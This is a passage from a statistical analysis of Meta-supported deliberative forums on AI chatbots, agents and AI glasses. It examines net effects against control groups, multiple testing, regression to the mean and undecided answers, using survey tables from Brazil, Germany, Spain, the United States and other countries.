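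Two research papers have since used data from the 2023 forum, but neither tests whether the participants resembled the public. *Beyond Polarization* studies how opinions changed, and says that organisers recruit through professional polling firms "to ensure representativeness", which is an aim rather than a result. Most of the researchers work at Stanford, and two of them, Lodewijk Gelauff and Ashish Goel, also contributed to the official report on the forum.

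*DeliberationBench* is more independent, since only one of its three researchers is at Stanford and the others are at Oxford and Michigan. They use the 393 Americans' changes of opinion as a standard for judging chatbots' influence, and accept Stanford's account that deliberative polls use random, representative samples. If the 393 were unusually experienced with chatbots, the standard may not reflect how other Americans would change their minds.

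Their experiment does, however, make another check possible. They recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific, an online platform where people sign up to take part in studies, and asked each of them to rate proposals on one of twelve topics before talking to a chatbot. Six of the topics, with 34 proposals, came from Meta's forum. Someone could compare those first ratings, from about 340 people per topic, with the forum participants' first ratings. The comparison would be imperfect, since Prolific's members are volunteers too and answered about two years later, after many more Americans had used chatbots. But the researchers also asked about previous AI use, so the comparison could be made separately for people who had used AI and people who hadn't.

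A Meta-supported consortium of independent researchers from around the world may produce a fuller evaluation. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced the consortium when it released the 2024 results, and said the researchers would evaluate the forums' data, publish papers and meet at an academic conference. The announcement doesn't specify which data they would receive. They could use the ratings of participants and control groups to study changes of opinion in detail, but to test representativeness they would also need the baseline answers of people who weren't interested and people who were invited but didn't attend.

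## How much opinion changed because of the deliberation

A weekend of discussion can change participants' minds whether or not they resemble the public. But people also revise their answers for reasons unrelated to the event, such as following the news, trying a chatbot at work, or rethinking a question they answered in a hurry. In 2023, Chang and colleagues used the control group to account for this, and they published its ratings of 36 proposals alongside those of the participants. The published results of the later forums are much less detailed, so most of the evidence comes from 2023.

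### Before-and-after change and net effect

The simplest measure is the *before-and-after change*, which is the participants' average rating after the forum minus their average before it. Difference-in-differences also subtracts the change in the control group:

net effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before)

The subtraction removes the influence of the news and of repeating the survey, as long as these affected both groups equally. It leaves the combined effect of everything only the participants experienced, including the information pack, the videos, the group discussions, the expert panels and any experimenting with chatbots that the invitation prompted. It can't separate the effects of these experiences.

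Economists use the term *parallel trends* for the assumption that both groups' ratings would have changed alike without the forum. Selective attendance makes this assumption uncertain for 2023, but the organisers could have checked it by surveying everyone twice before the event. Similar changes in the two groups' ratings between those surveys would have made the assumption more plausible.

### Using past conversations without telling the user

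In 2023, participants in all four countries became less favourable to the proposal that chatbots should use a person's past conversations to offer the best experience, even if the person is not informed.

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants before | 5.08 | 4.14 | 5.04 | 5.11 |
| Participants after | 4.02 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.15 |
| *Participants' change* | −1.06 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.97 |
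| Control group before | 5.75 | 4.43 | 5.07 | 5.14 |
| Control group after | 5.85 | 3.98 | 4.85 | 4.77 |
| *Control group's change* | +0.09 | −0.45 | −0.21 | −0.37 |
| **Net effect** | −1.15 | −0.46 | −0.49 | −0.60 |
| Significant? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

For Brazil, the calculation is (4.02 − 5.08) − (5.85 − 5.75) = −1.16, or −1.15 with unrounded ratings. The control group's rating barely changed, so the forum's estimated effect is close to the participants' own change of −1.06.

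German participants' ratings fell almost as far as Brazilian participants' did, but the German control group's rating fell half as much without any deliberation. The net effect in Germany was −0.46, which is not statistically significant. Without the control group, deliberation would have seemed to change opinion nearly as much in Germany as in Brazil.

Germany's non-significant result doesn't show that deliberation had no effect there. Spain's net effect was only 0.03 points larger and was significant. Chang and colleagues give no standard errors, but in every country effects become significant at about half a point, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.25. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about −0.95 to just above zero for Germany, and from about −1.6 to −0.7 for Brazil.

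Agreement between the countries is better evidence than any single country's result. The four net effects average −0.67. If each has a standard error of 0.25, the standard error of the average is about 0.125, so an average that far from zero is very unlikely to be due to chance.

A related proposal would let chatbots use past conversations if users are informed and can see and delete their history. The net effects of deliberation on support for it were +0.57 in Brazil, +0.33 in Germany, +0.99 in Spain and +0.51 in the United States, all significant except Germany's. The forum seems to have made people more willing to let chatbots use their conversations if they are told about it, and less willing if they are not.

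### Thirty significant effects in 144 tests

Chang and colleagues tested 36 proposals in four countries, which makes 144 net effects. Thirty were significant at the 5% level.

| | Significant before-and-after changes | Significant net effects | Largest net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 12 | 7 | −1.15, using past conversations without informing the user |
| Germany | 13 | 8 | +1.01, taking information mainly from the user's national organisations |
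| Spain | 12 | 11 | +0.99, using past conversations if users are informed and can delete them |
| United States | 16 | 4 | −0.60, using past conversations without informing the user |
| *Total* | 53 | 30 | |

(The Spanish figure of 12 includes three changes with a significance mark in the main text but not in the appendix.)

After comparison with the control group, 28 of the 53 before-and-after changes were no longer significant, while five effects were significant where the participants' own change had not been. A change could lose significance even when the control group's average stayed the same, as happened when American participants became 0.41 points more favourable to letting users control how predictable a chatbot is. The net effect was also 0.41, but it was not significant, because subtracting the control group's change adds that group's random error. With 393 participants and 244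 people in the control group, the standard error of the net effect is about 1.6 times that of the participants' change alone.

As with the gaps before the event, some of these results would be significant by chance alone. Even if the forum had changed nobody's mind, 144 tests at the 5% level should produce about seven false positives (144 × 0.05 = 7.2). Statisticians call this the *multiple testing* problem. A stricter level should produce fewer false positives.

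| Significance level | Net effects that reached it | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 7.2 |
| 1% | 10 | 1.4 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 0.1 |

The forum clearly had some effects, but up to about seven of the 30 may be false alarms, and we can't tell which from the counts. False alarms may also come in clusters, because the same people rated all the proposals. For example, someone who answered several privacy questions in an unusually cautious mood would push all of those results in the same direction.

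The number of effects in the United States is not convincing evidence by itself, because four or more would appear by chance in a country about one time in ten if its 36 tests were independent. The two American effects on past conversations are more credible because similar effects appeared in the other countries.

The *Bonferroni correction* reduces the risk of false positives by dividing the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For the 36 tests in one country, each effect would have to be significant at the 0.14% level. Four effects pass because they were significant at the 0.1% level: the largest effect in each of Brazil, Germany and Spain, and a 0.90 increase in Spanish support for using past conversations if the user is informed. A few others may pass, but Chang and colleagues don't give the exact p-values needed to check.

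This correction is strict and would discard some real effects. A less strict method controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected proportion of false alarms among the results that a researcher declares significant. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab says it applied this kind of correction to its comparison of educational groups at the American wearables forum, but does not say so for its figures on changes of opinion.

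Statistically significant estimates are also likely to be larger than the true effects. With a standard error of 0.25, an estimate has to reach about half a point to be significant. If the true effect is 0.3 points, only about one study in five would produce a significant estimate, and those estimates would average 0.63. The largest of 36 estimates is especially likely to be too high, so Germany's net effect of 1.01 is probably an overestimate even if the effect is real.

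Two of the 30 effects are not reliable measures of opinion. These are the effects of about 0.2 in Spain and the United States on how often a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot. The question had four options, from "every time" to "unnecessary". The published averages match the percentages only if these options count as 1 to 4 and "don't know" counts as 5, so an undecided person raises the average more than someone who chose "unnecessary". Without the "don't know" answers, the Spanish participants' average would have risen by 0.19 instead of the published 0.09.

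On ten of the 36 proposals, the net effect had the same sign in all four countries, compared with the four or five expected if the signs were random. The ten include the two proposals on past conversations. Support grew in every country for predictable chatbots when their main purpose is to provide information, for peer-reviewed sources, for standardised answers that don't rely on user data, and for using online activity only with the user's permission. Opposition to humanlike chatbots that don't inform the user also grew in every country, although only the Brazilian effect was significant.

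On other proposals, opinion moved in opposite directions in different countries. Support for presenting international organisations' perspectives, even where they conflict with local ones, fell by 0.55 in Brazil and rose by 0.49 in Spain. The effect on support for letting people use chatbots in their relationships without the other person knowing was −0.73 in Brazil and +0.45 in Germany. All four effects were significant. The forums may have persuaded people of different things in different countries, but the German effect has another possible explanation.

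### The German effects and regression to the mean

The largest effect in Germany was on the proposal that chatbots should take their information mainly from the user's national organisations. Participants' ratings rose by 0.48, from 5.32 to 5.80, while those of the control group, which did not deliberate, fell by 0.53, from 6.02 to 5.49. The control group's decline therefore accounts for about half of the net effect of 1.01.

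If German opinion really was turning against national sources that autumn, the participants would presumably have turned against them too without the forum, so the net effect should include the control group's fall. But the control group had only 236 people, and its fall may have been due to chance. In that case, the participants' own change of 0.48 would be closer to the forum's true effect.

For secret help with relationships, the whole effect comes from the fall in the control group's rating, from 3.88 to 3.31. The participants' rating fell only from 3.16 to 3.04. In a difference-in-differences analysis, this means the forum kept the participants' rating from falling as much as the control group's. It is at least as plausible that the participants' rating had little room to fall, since they started out more opposed than the control group was at the end.

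German participants and the German control group differed significantly on 13 proposals before the event. Five of Germany's eight significant effects were on these proposals. In all five, participants rose relative to the control group if they had started lower and fell if they had started higher.

*Regression to the mean* would produce this pattern. An unusually high or low measurement tends to be followed by one closer to the average, because part of what made it unusual was luck. A student who gets the best mark in the class on one test will probably do slightly less well on the next, even with no change in ability. Luck affects survey answers too, because a person's rating depends partly on a settled opinion and partly on mood, haste or how they read the question.

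The connection with difference-in-differences is clearer if the formula is rearranged:

net effect = gap after − gap before

where the gap is the participants' average minus the control group's. Suppose the groups truly agree, but passing moods put participants 0.4 points lower in the first survey. If the moods have gone by the second survey, the gap will be about zero and the net effect about +0.4, even though the forum changed nothing.

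Only the temporary part of a gap disappears in this way. If one group happened to contain more people with settled doubts about chatbots, they would still have those doubts a month later. For a gap that arose by chance, the expected shrinkage is

expected shrinkage = (1 − r) × gap before

where r is the correlation between people's answers in two surveys without any deliberation in between. Chang and colleagues don't report this correlation, so the last column below assumes a value of 0.6. A starting gap would then shrink by 40% on average without any help from the forum.

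| Proposal in Germany | Gap before | Gap after | Net effect | Net effect after allowing for 40% shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take information mainly from national organisations | −0.70 | +0.31 | +1.01 | +0.73 |
| Present perspectives from the country where the chatbot was created | −0.35 | +0.16 | +0.51 | +0.37 |
| Let informed users use chatbots in any way, including for romance | −1.06 | −0.45 | +0.60 | +0.18 |
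| Let people use chatbots in relationships without the other person knowing | −0.72 | −0.27 | +0.45 | +0.16 |
| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship | +0.64 | +0.21 | −0.43 | −0.18 |

Under this assumption, the effects on romance, secret help with relationships and companionship would be too small to distinguish from chance, but the effect on national sources would still be fairly large.

There are good reasons not to dismiss all five effects. The German gaps look more like lasting differences between attendees and people who only answered surveys than like passing moods, and lasting differences would not shrink by themselves. Of the 13 significant gaps, eight narrowed or reversed, four widened and one stayed about the same. Strong regression to the mean would probably have narrowed more of them. Participants may also have moved towards the control group because they heard good arguments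 for positions they had initially rejected. The published averages are consistent with either regression to the mean or persuasion.

Someone with access to the individual ratings could compare participants only with members of the control group who gave the same first rating. If the German effects remained about as large, regression to the mean could not explain them. Selective dropout could still bias the results, but the two methods would show how much the results depend on the starting gap.

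Regression to the mean cannot explain the large Brazilian effect on past conversations, because it should have narrowed the gap between participants and the control group. Instead, participants went from 0.67 points below the control group to 1.83 points below it. If chance differences in the first survey contributed to the initial gap, the published effect of −1.15 is too small in magnitude.

### What the 2023 participants favoured

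Participants held most of the same opinions at the end as at the beginning. Apart from the question on bot disclosure, the comparison with the control group covers 35 proposals in four countries, and only four of the 140 national averages crossed the midpoint of the scale between the surveys. In Brazil, Spain and the United States, participants went on average from slightly approving of using past conversations without informing the user to disapproving of it. In the United States, they also came to approve slightly of presenting local organisations' perspectives whatever their human rights records.

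The table shows the percentage of participants in favour of several proposals after the discussions.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations if users are informed and can delete them | 83.4% | 81.4% | 87.8% | 78.0% |
| Use past conversations even if users are not informed | 30.2% | 24.7% | 37.9% | 34.0% |
| Be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | 63.4% | 57.9% | 61.5% | 51.7% |
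| Be as humanlike as possible even if the user is not informed | 23.6% | 14.8% | 18.8% | 18.7% |
| Help with relationships if the other person knows | 57.3% | 61.6% | 54.4% | 52.1% |
| Help with relationships without the other person knowing | 29.0% | 18.3% | 18.7% | 25.9% |
| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship | 78.2% | 77.8% | 76.6% | 72.8% |
| Let informed users use chatbots in any way, including for romance | 37.7% | 37.2% | 37.2% | 36.6% |

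Participants cared a great deal about whether people know what a chatbot is doing. Support for humanlike chatbots was 33 to 43 percentage points higher when the proposal said that the user would be informed. The difference had already been 24 to 36 points before the discussions, so the forum strengthened a preference that most participants brought with them. (Percentages in favour can also rise because fewer people are undecided, which makes changes in the average ratings a safer measure of persuasion.)

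In every country, fewer than two in five participants supported unrestricted use that included romance, even if users are informed. Participants were divided on chatbots that may offend, which 49.7% supported in Brazil, 41.9% in Germany, 50.8% in Spain and 50.7% in the United States if users are informed.

Some of the larger changes were not compared with changes in the control group. One question asked whether chatbots should be humanlike, without mentioning whether the user would know. The average rose from 4.80 to 5.57 in Spain and fell from 5.20 to 4.77 in Germany, and both changes were significant. It also fell below the midpoint in the United States, from 5.09 to 4.91, but not significantly. Chang and colleagues left this question out of the comparison with the control group, so it's unclear how much of the change in Spain or Germany was due to the forum.

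### Knowledge and chatbot use

Participants in 2023 answered five factual questions about AI before and after the event. The briefing materials contained all the answers.

| Question | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways of using chatbots | 39.8% → 45.2% | 40.2% → 45.1% | 59.8% → 63.0% | 69.1% → 76.0% |
| Challenges of using chatbots | 23.1% → 26.3% | 30.8% → 43.4% | 33.4% → 46.6% | 51.2% → 63.4% |
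| How chatbots work | 38.2% → 36.5% | 43.9% → 49.4% | 40.5% → 46.8% | 29.5% → 37.3% |
| What "hallucinations" are | 25.3% → 32.7% | 39.5% → 60.0% | 29.1% → 45.5% | 34.0% → 49.6% |
| What data language models train on | 22.9% → 27.3% | 27.7% → 41.3% | 12.9% → 21.2% | 19.5% → 24.4% |

The share of correct answers rose in 19 of the 20 cases. The biggest gain in each country was on hallucinations, which are false or invented statements by a chatbot. On average, the share rose by 11 percentage points in Germany, between 9 and 10 in Spain and the United States, and under 4 in Brazil. In Brazil, the share was still below half on every question after the weekend of deliberation.

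Chang and colleagues found that on questions with a single right answer, correct answers rose as "don't know" answers fell. They infer that participants were mostly learning something new rather than correcting a false belief. The published gains are not compared with a control group, so they may partly reflect people looking up the answers because they had taken the survey. That is unlikely to account for the 20-point gain among Germans on the question about hallucinations, but it could explain much of a gain of 3 or 4 points.

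Americans at the 2025 wearables forum also had mixed gains in knowledge. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, the share who could identify a description of frontier AI (the most advanced models) rose from 51.2% to 78.7%, and the share who knew what hallucinations are rose from 38.4% to 55.0%. Knowledge of how AI models learn rose less, from 40.0% to 47.2%. The share who knew what data language models use went from 12.0% to 13.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The lab concludes that deliberation clarified definitions but did not necessarily improve understanding of how AI works.

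The 2024 participants also learned some facts, but the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab notes in its research brief that they still found the more technical aspects difficult.

The share of participants who had used a chatbot rose by the end of the 2023 forum, from 62.0% to 74.3% in Brazil, from 61.7% to 69.0% in Germany, from 64.2% to 73.6% in Spain and from 59.5% to 71.3% in the United States. Chang and colleagues attribute the increases to the deliberations, but they don't report how many members of the control group tried a chatbot in the same period.

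Chatbot use was spreading quickly in 2023, but not quickly enough to explain most of the increase among American participants. The share who had ever used a chatbot, which can hardly fall, rose by nearly 12 points between two surveys. Pew Research Center's polls show the share of American adults who had used ChatGPT rising by five points in the seven months from July 2023 to February 2024. The invitation or the event probably prompted many participants to try a chatbot. In Turkey, the share who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84% at the 2024 forum, again without a published comparison.

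### Views of AI's impact, 2023 to 2025

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab collected the percentages of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives. It says the measure combines three questions, on everyday life, work and personal life.

| Forum | Country | Before | After | Change in points | Control group comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 | None published |
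| 2023 | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 | None published |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 | None published |
| 2023 | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 | None published |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% | +11.5 | None published |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% | +11.8 | None published |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% | +8.4 | None published |
| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% | +11.7 | None published |
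| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% | +1.1 | None published |
| 2025 wearables | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% | +9.0 | None published |

The share rose in all ten cases, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could have risen partly for reasons other than the forums. All three forums had control groups that answered surveys before and after, so the lab should be able to calculate net effects for any of these questions that it also asked the control groups.

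Participants came to agree more with some criticisms of AI and less with others. In 2023, agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose from 52.6% to 63.9% in Spain and from 57.3% to 69.0% in the United States. In Germany, agreement that chatbots raise concerns about privacy and data security rose from 59.1% to 68.8%. But fewer participants in every country thought that chatbots would make students lose their ability to think critically. An event that only promoted AI would probably have made participants less worried about bias and privacy too.

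The American figures look like a fall over time, from 54.4% after the 2023 forum to 47.2% after the 2025 one. The difference is 7.2 percentage points, but the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab mistakenly gives it as 9.7 in its 2026 report on the wearables forum. In the same sentence, the Lab attributes the 47.2% to the industry-wide forum, although elsewhere in the report it describes the figure as a result of the wearables forum.

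These are two separate samples, of 393 and 319 people, so the difference does not show that anyone changed their mind. If both had been simple random samples, the difference of 7.2 points would have a standard error of about 3.8 and fall just short of statistical significance. The difference before the discussions is larger, at 11.6 points, or about three standard errors. American opinion may well have become less favourable between 2023 and 2025. But YouGov recruited the earlier sample and the source of the later one is unknown, so part of the difference may come from recruiting different kinds of people. To separate the two explanations, the lab would need to follow the same people or recruit both samples in the same way.

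### The forums on AI agents

The 2024 participants discussed 19 proposals on how AI agents should remember, personalise and interact. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced that participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, preferred agents tailored to their culture or region over standardised ones, and favoured humanlike agents that can respond to emotional cues. They also consistently favoured transparency and user control.

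The research brief reports that participants preferred to actively choose what an agent remembers, rather than have memory on by default or be asked only once. They wanted reminders that the agent could personalise their experience, and wanted to know when it was detecting their emotions. They also favoured agents that ask clarifying questions before answering. As in 2023, participants were more accepting of help with personal relationships if the other person knew about it.

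The lab and Meta describe the finding on memory differently. The lab's announcement says that participants supported it "especially if" transparency and user controls are in place, which implies some support without them. Meta says that participants supported it "as long as" these are in place, which makes them a condition. The 2023 results fit Meta's wording better, since most participants in all four countries supported the use of past conversations with notice, and only a minority supported it without notice. Those were different countries, however, so the 2024 percentages would be needed to determine which wording is more accurate.

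Neither summary gives before-and-after ratings or net effects for the 19 proposals, but the brief shows which general statements about AI gained or lost approval. Participants became more likely to agree that agents save companies time and resources and help people become more creative, and less likely to agree that proactive agents are intrusive. They also became less likely to think that AI will make people feel less lonely. In 2023, agreement with nearly the same statement about chatbots rose by 10.6 points in Spain, 7.6 in Germany and 5.7 in the United States, and stayed level in Brazil.

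Reliable net effects would be harder to find in the 2024 data than in the 2023 data because the national samples were smaller. The five countries had 887 participants and 1,033 people in the control group, or an average of about 177 participants and 207 controls per country. If ratings varied as much as in 2023, a country's net effect would have to reach about 0.6 points to be significant, which is larger than 17 of the 30 significant effects in 2023. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India*, an abstract for a conference paper on a national deliberative poll, reports only 271 completed surveys after the event. Before the event, the Indian participants were highly excited about using AI to gather information and least excited about using it for social interaction.

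At the industry-wide forum in 2025, participants from India and the United States favoured agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for high-stakes medical or financial ones. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that they were more open to risky uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. They again preferred agents adapted to their culture. According to Meta, they wanted agents to ask about their culture directly instead of guessing it from a person's location or language, and consistently prioritised knowing when they are dealing with an AI agent.

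Without published ratings from before the discussions, these findings don't show whether the forum changed participants' opinions. Participants may have held all of these views when they arrived.

### AI glasses in the United States

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's report on the American wearables forum gives ratings from before and after deliberation. The largest change was 1.30 points, which was larger than any net effect in 2023.

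| Proposal | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplaces and schools should decide how people use AI glasses there | 6.53 | 7.83 | +1.30 |
| There should be no rules for AI glasses at work or school | 3.42 | 2.29 | −1.13 |
| There should be no rules for AI glasses in public | 4.24 | 3.20 | −1.04 |
| People should decide for themselves how to use them in private settings | 7.48 | 8.30 | +0.83 |
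| The glasses should always process the surroundings and decide when to record | 3.12 | 2.35 | −0.76 |
| The glasses should record only when the user tells them to | 7.95 | 8.59 | +0.64 |

Participants wanted some rules, but not mainly from governments. After the discussions, 67.9% thought people should decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public, and 38.9% thought governments should decide. Some supported both. Participants distrusted governments' motives and competence, and doubted that anyone could enforce the rules. For workplaces and schools, 80.4% wanted the institution to decide, partly because they worried about students cheating.

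They were less enthusiastic about the glasses themselves. Between 31% and 39% agreed with each of four statements that the glasses would help them in daily life or at work. The lab also asked about a future in which many people wear AI glasses, and the answers were much the same as for the present.

Of the 33 ratings in the report's tables, 16 changed significantly between the first and second surveys, compared with one or two expected by chance. However, the lab compares participants with the control group only at the start, even though the control group also completed the second survey. In 2023, American participants also had 16 significant before-and-after changes, but only four remained significant after comparison with the control group.

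The largest changes in 2025 would probably remain after accounting for changes in the control group. No control group in 2023 moved by more than 0.58 points on any proposal. If the 2025 control group had moved that far in the same direction as the participants, the net effects for the three changes of more than a point would still be about 0.5 to 0.7 points. A smaller change, such as the 0.41-point rise in agreement that the glasses would help people do what they need to do in daily life, could disappear.

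## What the deliberation added to an ordinary online poll

YouGov recruited the participants in the 2023 forum from its opt-in panels, the kind of pool that polling firms use for ordinary online polls. People who explain deliberative polling often contrast a scientific sample of the public with the volunteers who answer online polls, and CDDRL announced the 2023 results as the views of "scientific samples" in four countries. That contrast is wrong for this forum, so any advantage the forum has over an ordinary online poll must come from something other than the source of its participants.

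### Three ways a forum can differ from a poll

A forum's results can differ from a poll's because different people answer, because participants have learned something, or because the organisers ask the question differently. The baseline survey is the closest thing to an ordinary poll of the same population, and it helps separate these three causes.

| | Baseline survey, 2023 | Final survey, 2023 |
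|---|---|---|
| Who answers | About 4,000 panel members per country who agreed to take a survey | The 336 to 414 per country who also gave up a weekend |
| What they have learned | Whatever they already knew about chatbots | The same, plus the information pack, the discussions and the experts' answers |
| How the question is put | A list of proposals, with little time to think about each | The same proposals, after hours of arguments for and against |

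The most useful comparison is between participants' first and last answers. The same people rated the same proposals twice, so the change can't be due to wording or to who answered, though news or second thoughts could still explain it. Readers could measure the effect of who answered only if Stanford published the first ratings from everyone in the baseline survey. The effect of wording is easier to see because the agenda included several versions of some proposals.

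Deliberation changed American participants' most popular answer when Chang and colleagues asked how often a chatbot should tell people that it is a chatbot. Before the forum, "every time" led with 33.6%, narrowly ahead of once at registration and periodically. Afterwards it fell to third with 19%, ahead only of no notice at all, while 39% wanted a single notice at registration and 37% wanted periodic ones. A company that relied on the first survey might have built an option that its users would like less than either of those after thinking about it.

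Most of the changes were smaller, and one widely quoted figure exaggerates them. Meta wrote that participants' perspectives changed by as much as 20.5% on some questions, but the largest shifts in support for or opposition to a proposal in the published tables were about 16 percentage points. The share of Germans who knew what chatbot "hallucinations" are did rise by 20.5 points, so Meta seems to have reported a gain in knowledge as a change of opinion.

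### Undecided answers

The most consistent change was that fewer people were undecided. The table gives the average share of participants who chose "don't know", calculated from the published results. It covers 26 questions from the 2023 forum and the 27 proposals about AI glasses that Americans rated in 2025.

| Forum | Undecided before | Undecided after |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, Brazil | 6.7% | 4.7% |
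| 2023, Germany | 10.0% | 4.6% |
| 2023, Spain | 7.3% | 4.3% |
| 2023, United States | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| 2025 wearables, United States | 9.6% | 2.8% |

Support for a proposal can rise when undecided people make up their minds, even if nobody abandons an earlier opinion. In the wearables forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked whether people should decide for themselves how to use AI glasses in public. American support rose from 59.2% to 67.9%, while the undecided share fell from 10.7% to 1.7% and opposition barely changed, from 19.0% to 17.9%. The average rating rose only from 6.76 to 7.06, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.163).

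A short calculation shows how much of the increase came from the undecided. Suppose the people who made up their minds had divided in the same way as those who already had an opinion. Support would then have been

59.2 × (100 − 1.7) / (100 − 10.7) = 59.2 × 98.3 / 89.3 ≈ 65.2%

The fall in undecided answers would therefore account for about 6.0 of the 8.7 points. The other 2.7 points could come from persuasion, a more favourable split among the newly decided, or chance.

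Support and opposition sometimes both rose after deliberation. Support rose from 41.3% to 46.0% for glasses that choose what to record but ask the wearer first, while opposition rose from 29.4% to 32.9%. The average rating stayed at 5.6, so it did not reflect either change. In Germany in 2023, support for letting informed users do anything they like with chatbots, including romance, rose from 25.7% to 37.2%, while opposition stayed at about 50%. The net gain in support came from people who had been undecided or had chosen the midpoint.

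Spain had a clearer case of persuasion. The share of participants who wanted chatbots to be humanlike rose from 37.7% to 53.7%. Excluding undecided participants, the share rose from 40.4% to 54.2%, so most of the increase remains. Chang and colleagues write that 16% of Spanish participants changed their minds on this question, but that figure is the net change. More people may have switched, in both directions, and some of the 16 points came from people who had been undecided.

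Polls also miss some uncertainty because people without an opinion don't always answer "don't know". In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked people in and around Cincinnati about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it. Fishkin cites such findings to argue that pollsters often record opinions that people invent on the spot. Some of the first ratings of chatbots were probably invented this way, since many participants had never considered, for example, whether an entertaining chatbot should answer serious questions. On that proposal, 23.5% of American participants were undecided before the forum and 12.9% afterwards.

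Deliberation may not have caused the whole decline in undecided answers. The control group might also have become more decided after seeing the questions once and thinking about them for a few weeks. Stanford has the data to settle this, but Chang and colleagues publish the control group's average ratings without its undecided answers, and the wearables report gives nothing from the control group's second survey.

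People can also hold opinions without being well informed. After the wearables forum, nearly everyone had a view on who should make the rules for AI glasses, but few Americans knew what data language models use. That may not matter much, because a person can judge whether a school should control recording in its classrooms without knowing how a model learns. It would matter more for proposals that depend on what the technology can reliably do.

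### Conditions

Many participants' answers depended on a condition, such as whether the user is informed. A poll can also find this if the pollster asks about the condition. The 2023 proposals on past conversations show how much of this came from the questions and how much from the discussions.

| A chatbot may use past conversations if... | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
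| *Before the forum* | | | | |
| the user is not informed | 41.6% | 33.7% | 44.9% | 43.7% |
| the user is informed | 78.0% | 77.0% | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| the user is informed and can delete them | 77.4% | 78.2% | 74.6% | 67.3% |
| *After the forum* | | | | |
| the user is not informed | 30.2% | 24.7% | 37.9% | 34.0% |
| the user is informed | 77.6% | 74.4% | 84.4% | 74.5% |
| the user is informed and can delete them | 83.4% | 81.4% | 87.8% | 78.0% |

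(The wording of the first proposal was "even if" the user is not informed.)

In the first survey, before deliberation, support was already 24 to 43 points higher when the user would be told. An ordinary poll that asked the question both with and without this condition would therefore have found most of the effect. The forum widened the gap in every country.

The right to delete past conversations is a better example of something that deliberation added. In the first survey, including this right changed support by at most 1.5 points in any country. After the discussions, it added between 3 and 7 points. Compared with the control group, the average rating of the version with deletion gained at least half a point on the version without it in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but only a tenth of a point in Spain. Participants may not have thought about deletion until someone in their group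 explained why it mattered or they read about it in the briefing materials.

Brazilians' answers on human rights changed in a similar way. Before the forum, 53.5% agreed that chatbots should present the perspectives of the user's national organisations whatever those organisations' human rights records, and 53.4% agreed with a version that excluded perspectives inconsistent with human rights. Afterwards, agreement fell to 43.7% for the first proposal and rose to 61.3% for the second. The first answers look like acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, but after the forum participants distinguished between the two proposals.

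Deliberation barely changed how much user permission mattered to participants in Germany. Before the discussion, 32.6% wanted chatbots to use data such as a person's online activity, and 58.6% did if the user gave permission. After a weekend of discussion, the shares were 32.1% and 58.4%. A well-written poll would have given nearly the same result at a small fraction of the cost.

Deliberation could also remove differences between groups. Before deliberating, Brazilians aged 18 to 24 were much more willing than older people to let chatbots use past conversations without telling the user. Their support fell by about 30 points during the forum, leaving them as opposed as people over 54. There were only about 52 of them, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but an ordinary pollster could easily have reported a generation gap.

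### Reasons in the transcripts

Researchers can look in the discussion transcripts for the reasons behind the ratings. An ordinary poll can ask people to explain an answer in a text box, but nobody replies to them. In a group, a person may hear an objection and add an exception to their original answer.

After deliberation, 72.7% of American participants opposed glasses that constantly process the surroundings and automatically determine when to record, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's account of the wearables discussions. Participants worried about leaks and about bystanders who don't want to be recorded, but some accepted automatic recording in an emergency. They also saw a use for disabled people, for whom the glasses could read text aloud or help with hearing, and who would find it tiresome to grant permission each time. A designer could act on these exceptions,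 but the overall rating of 2.35 out of 10 doesn't show them.

The transcripts can also keep readers from mistaking a low rating for a rejection of regulation. Only 15.2% of Americans thought that governments should decide how people use AI glasses in private settings, but in the discussions many said that governments and companies should provide basic protections, especially consent before recording. Some also feared that either could use the footage to watch people. Participants seem to have objected to detailed government rules for the home, and perhaps to officials seeing inside it, while still wanting some legal protection.

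Participants gave different reasons for letting people decide for themselves in public. Some argued that society had already adapted to smartphones with cameras and would develop similar manners for glasses. Others thought people would ignore any rules, or that anyone who misused the glasses should be held personally responsible. These views lead to different policies. Someone who thinks rules can't be enforced might support a technical safeguard, such as a recording light, that someone who trusts manners would consider unnecessary.

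The lab writes that "many" or "some" participants gave a particular reason, but doesn't give counts. It also doesn't say how many transcripts its researchers read or how they chose the quotations. The report therefore shows which arguments came up, but not how common they were. For 2023, Chang and colleagues left most of the analysis of reasons to later reports.

### The Global Dialogues survey on AI agents

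A survey that ran alongside the industry-wide forum makes it possible to compare deliberation with a quicker method on the same subject. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that gathers public opinion on AI, developed the survey in close partnership with the forum, according to its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*. The survey was the sixth round of the organisation's regular Global Dialogues, and it asked about 1,000 people how far they would trust AI agents to act for them.

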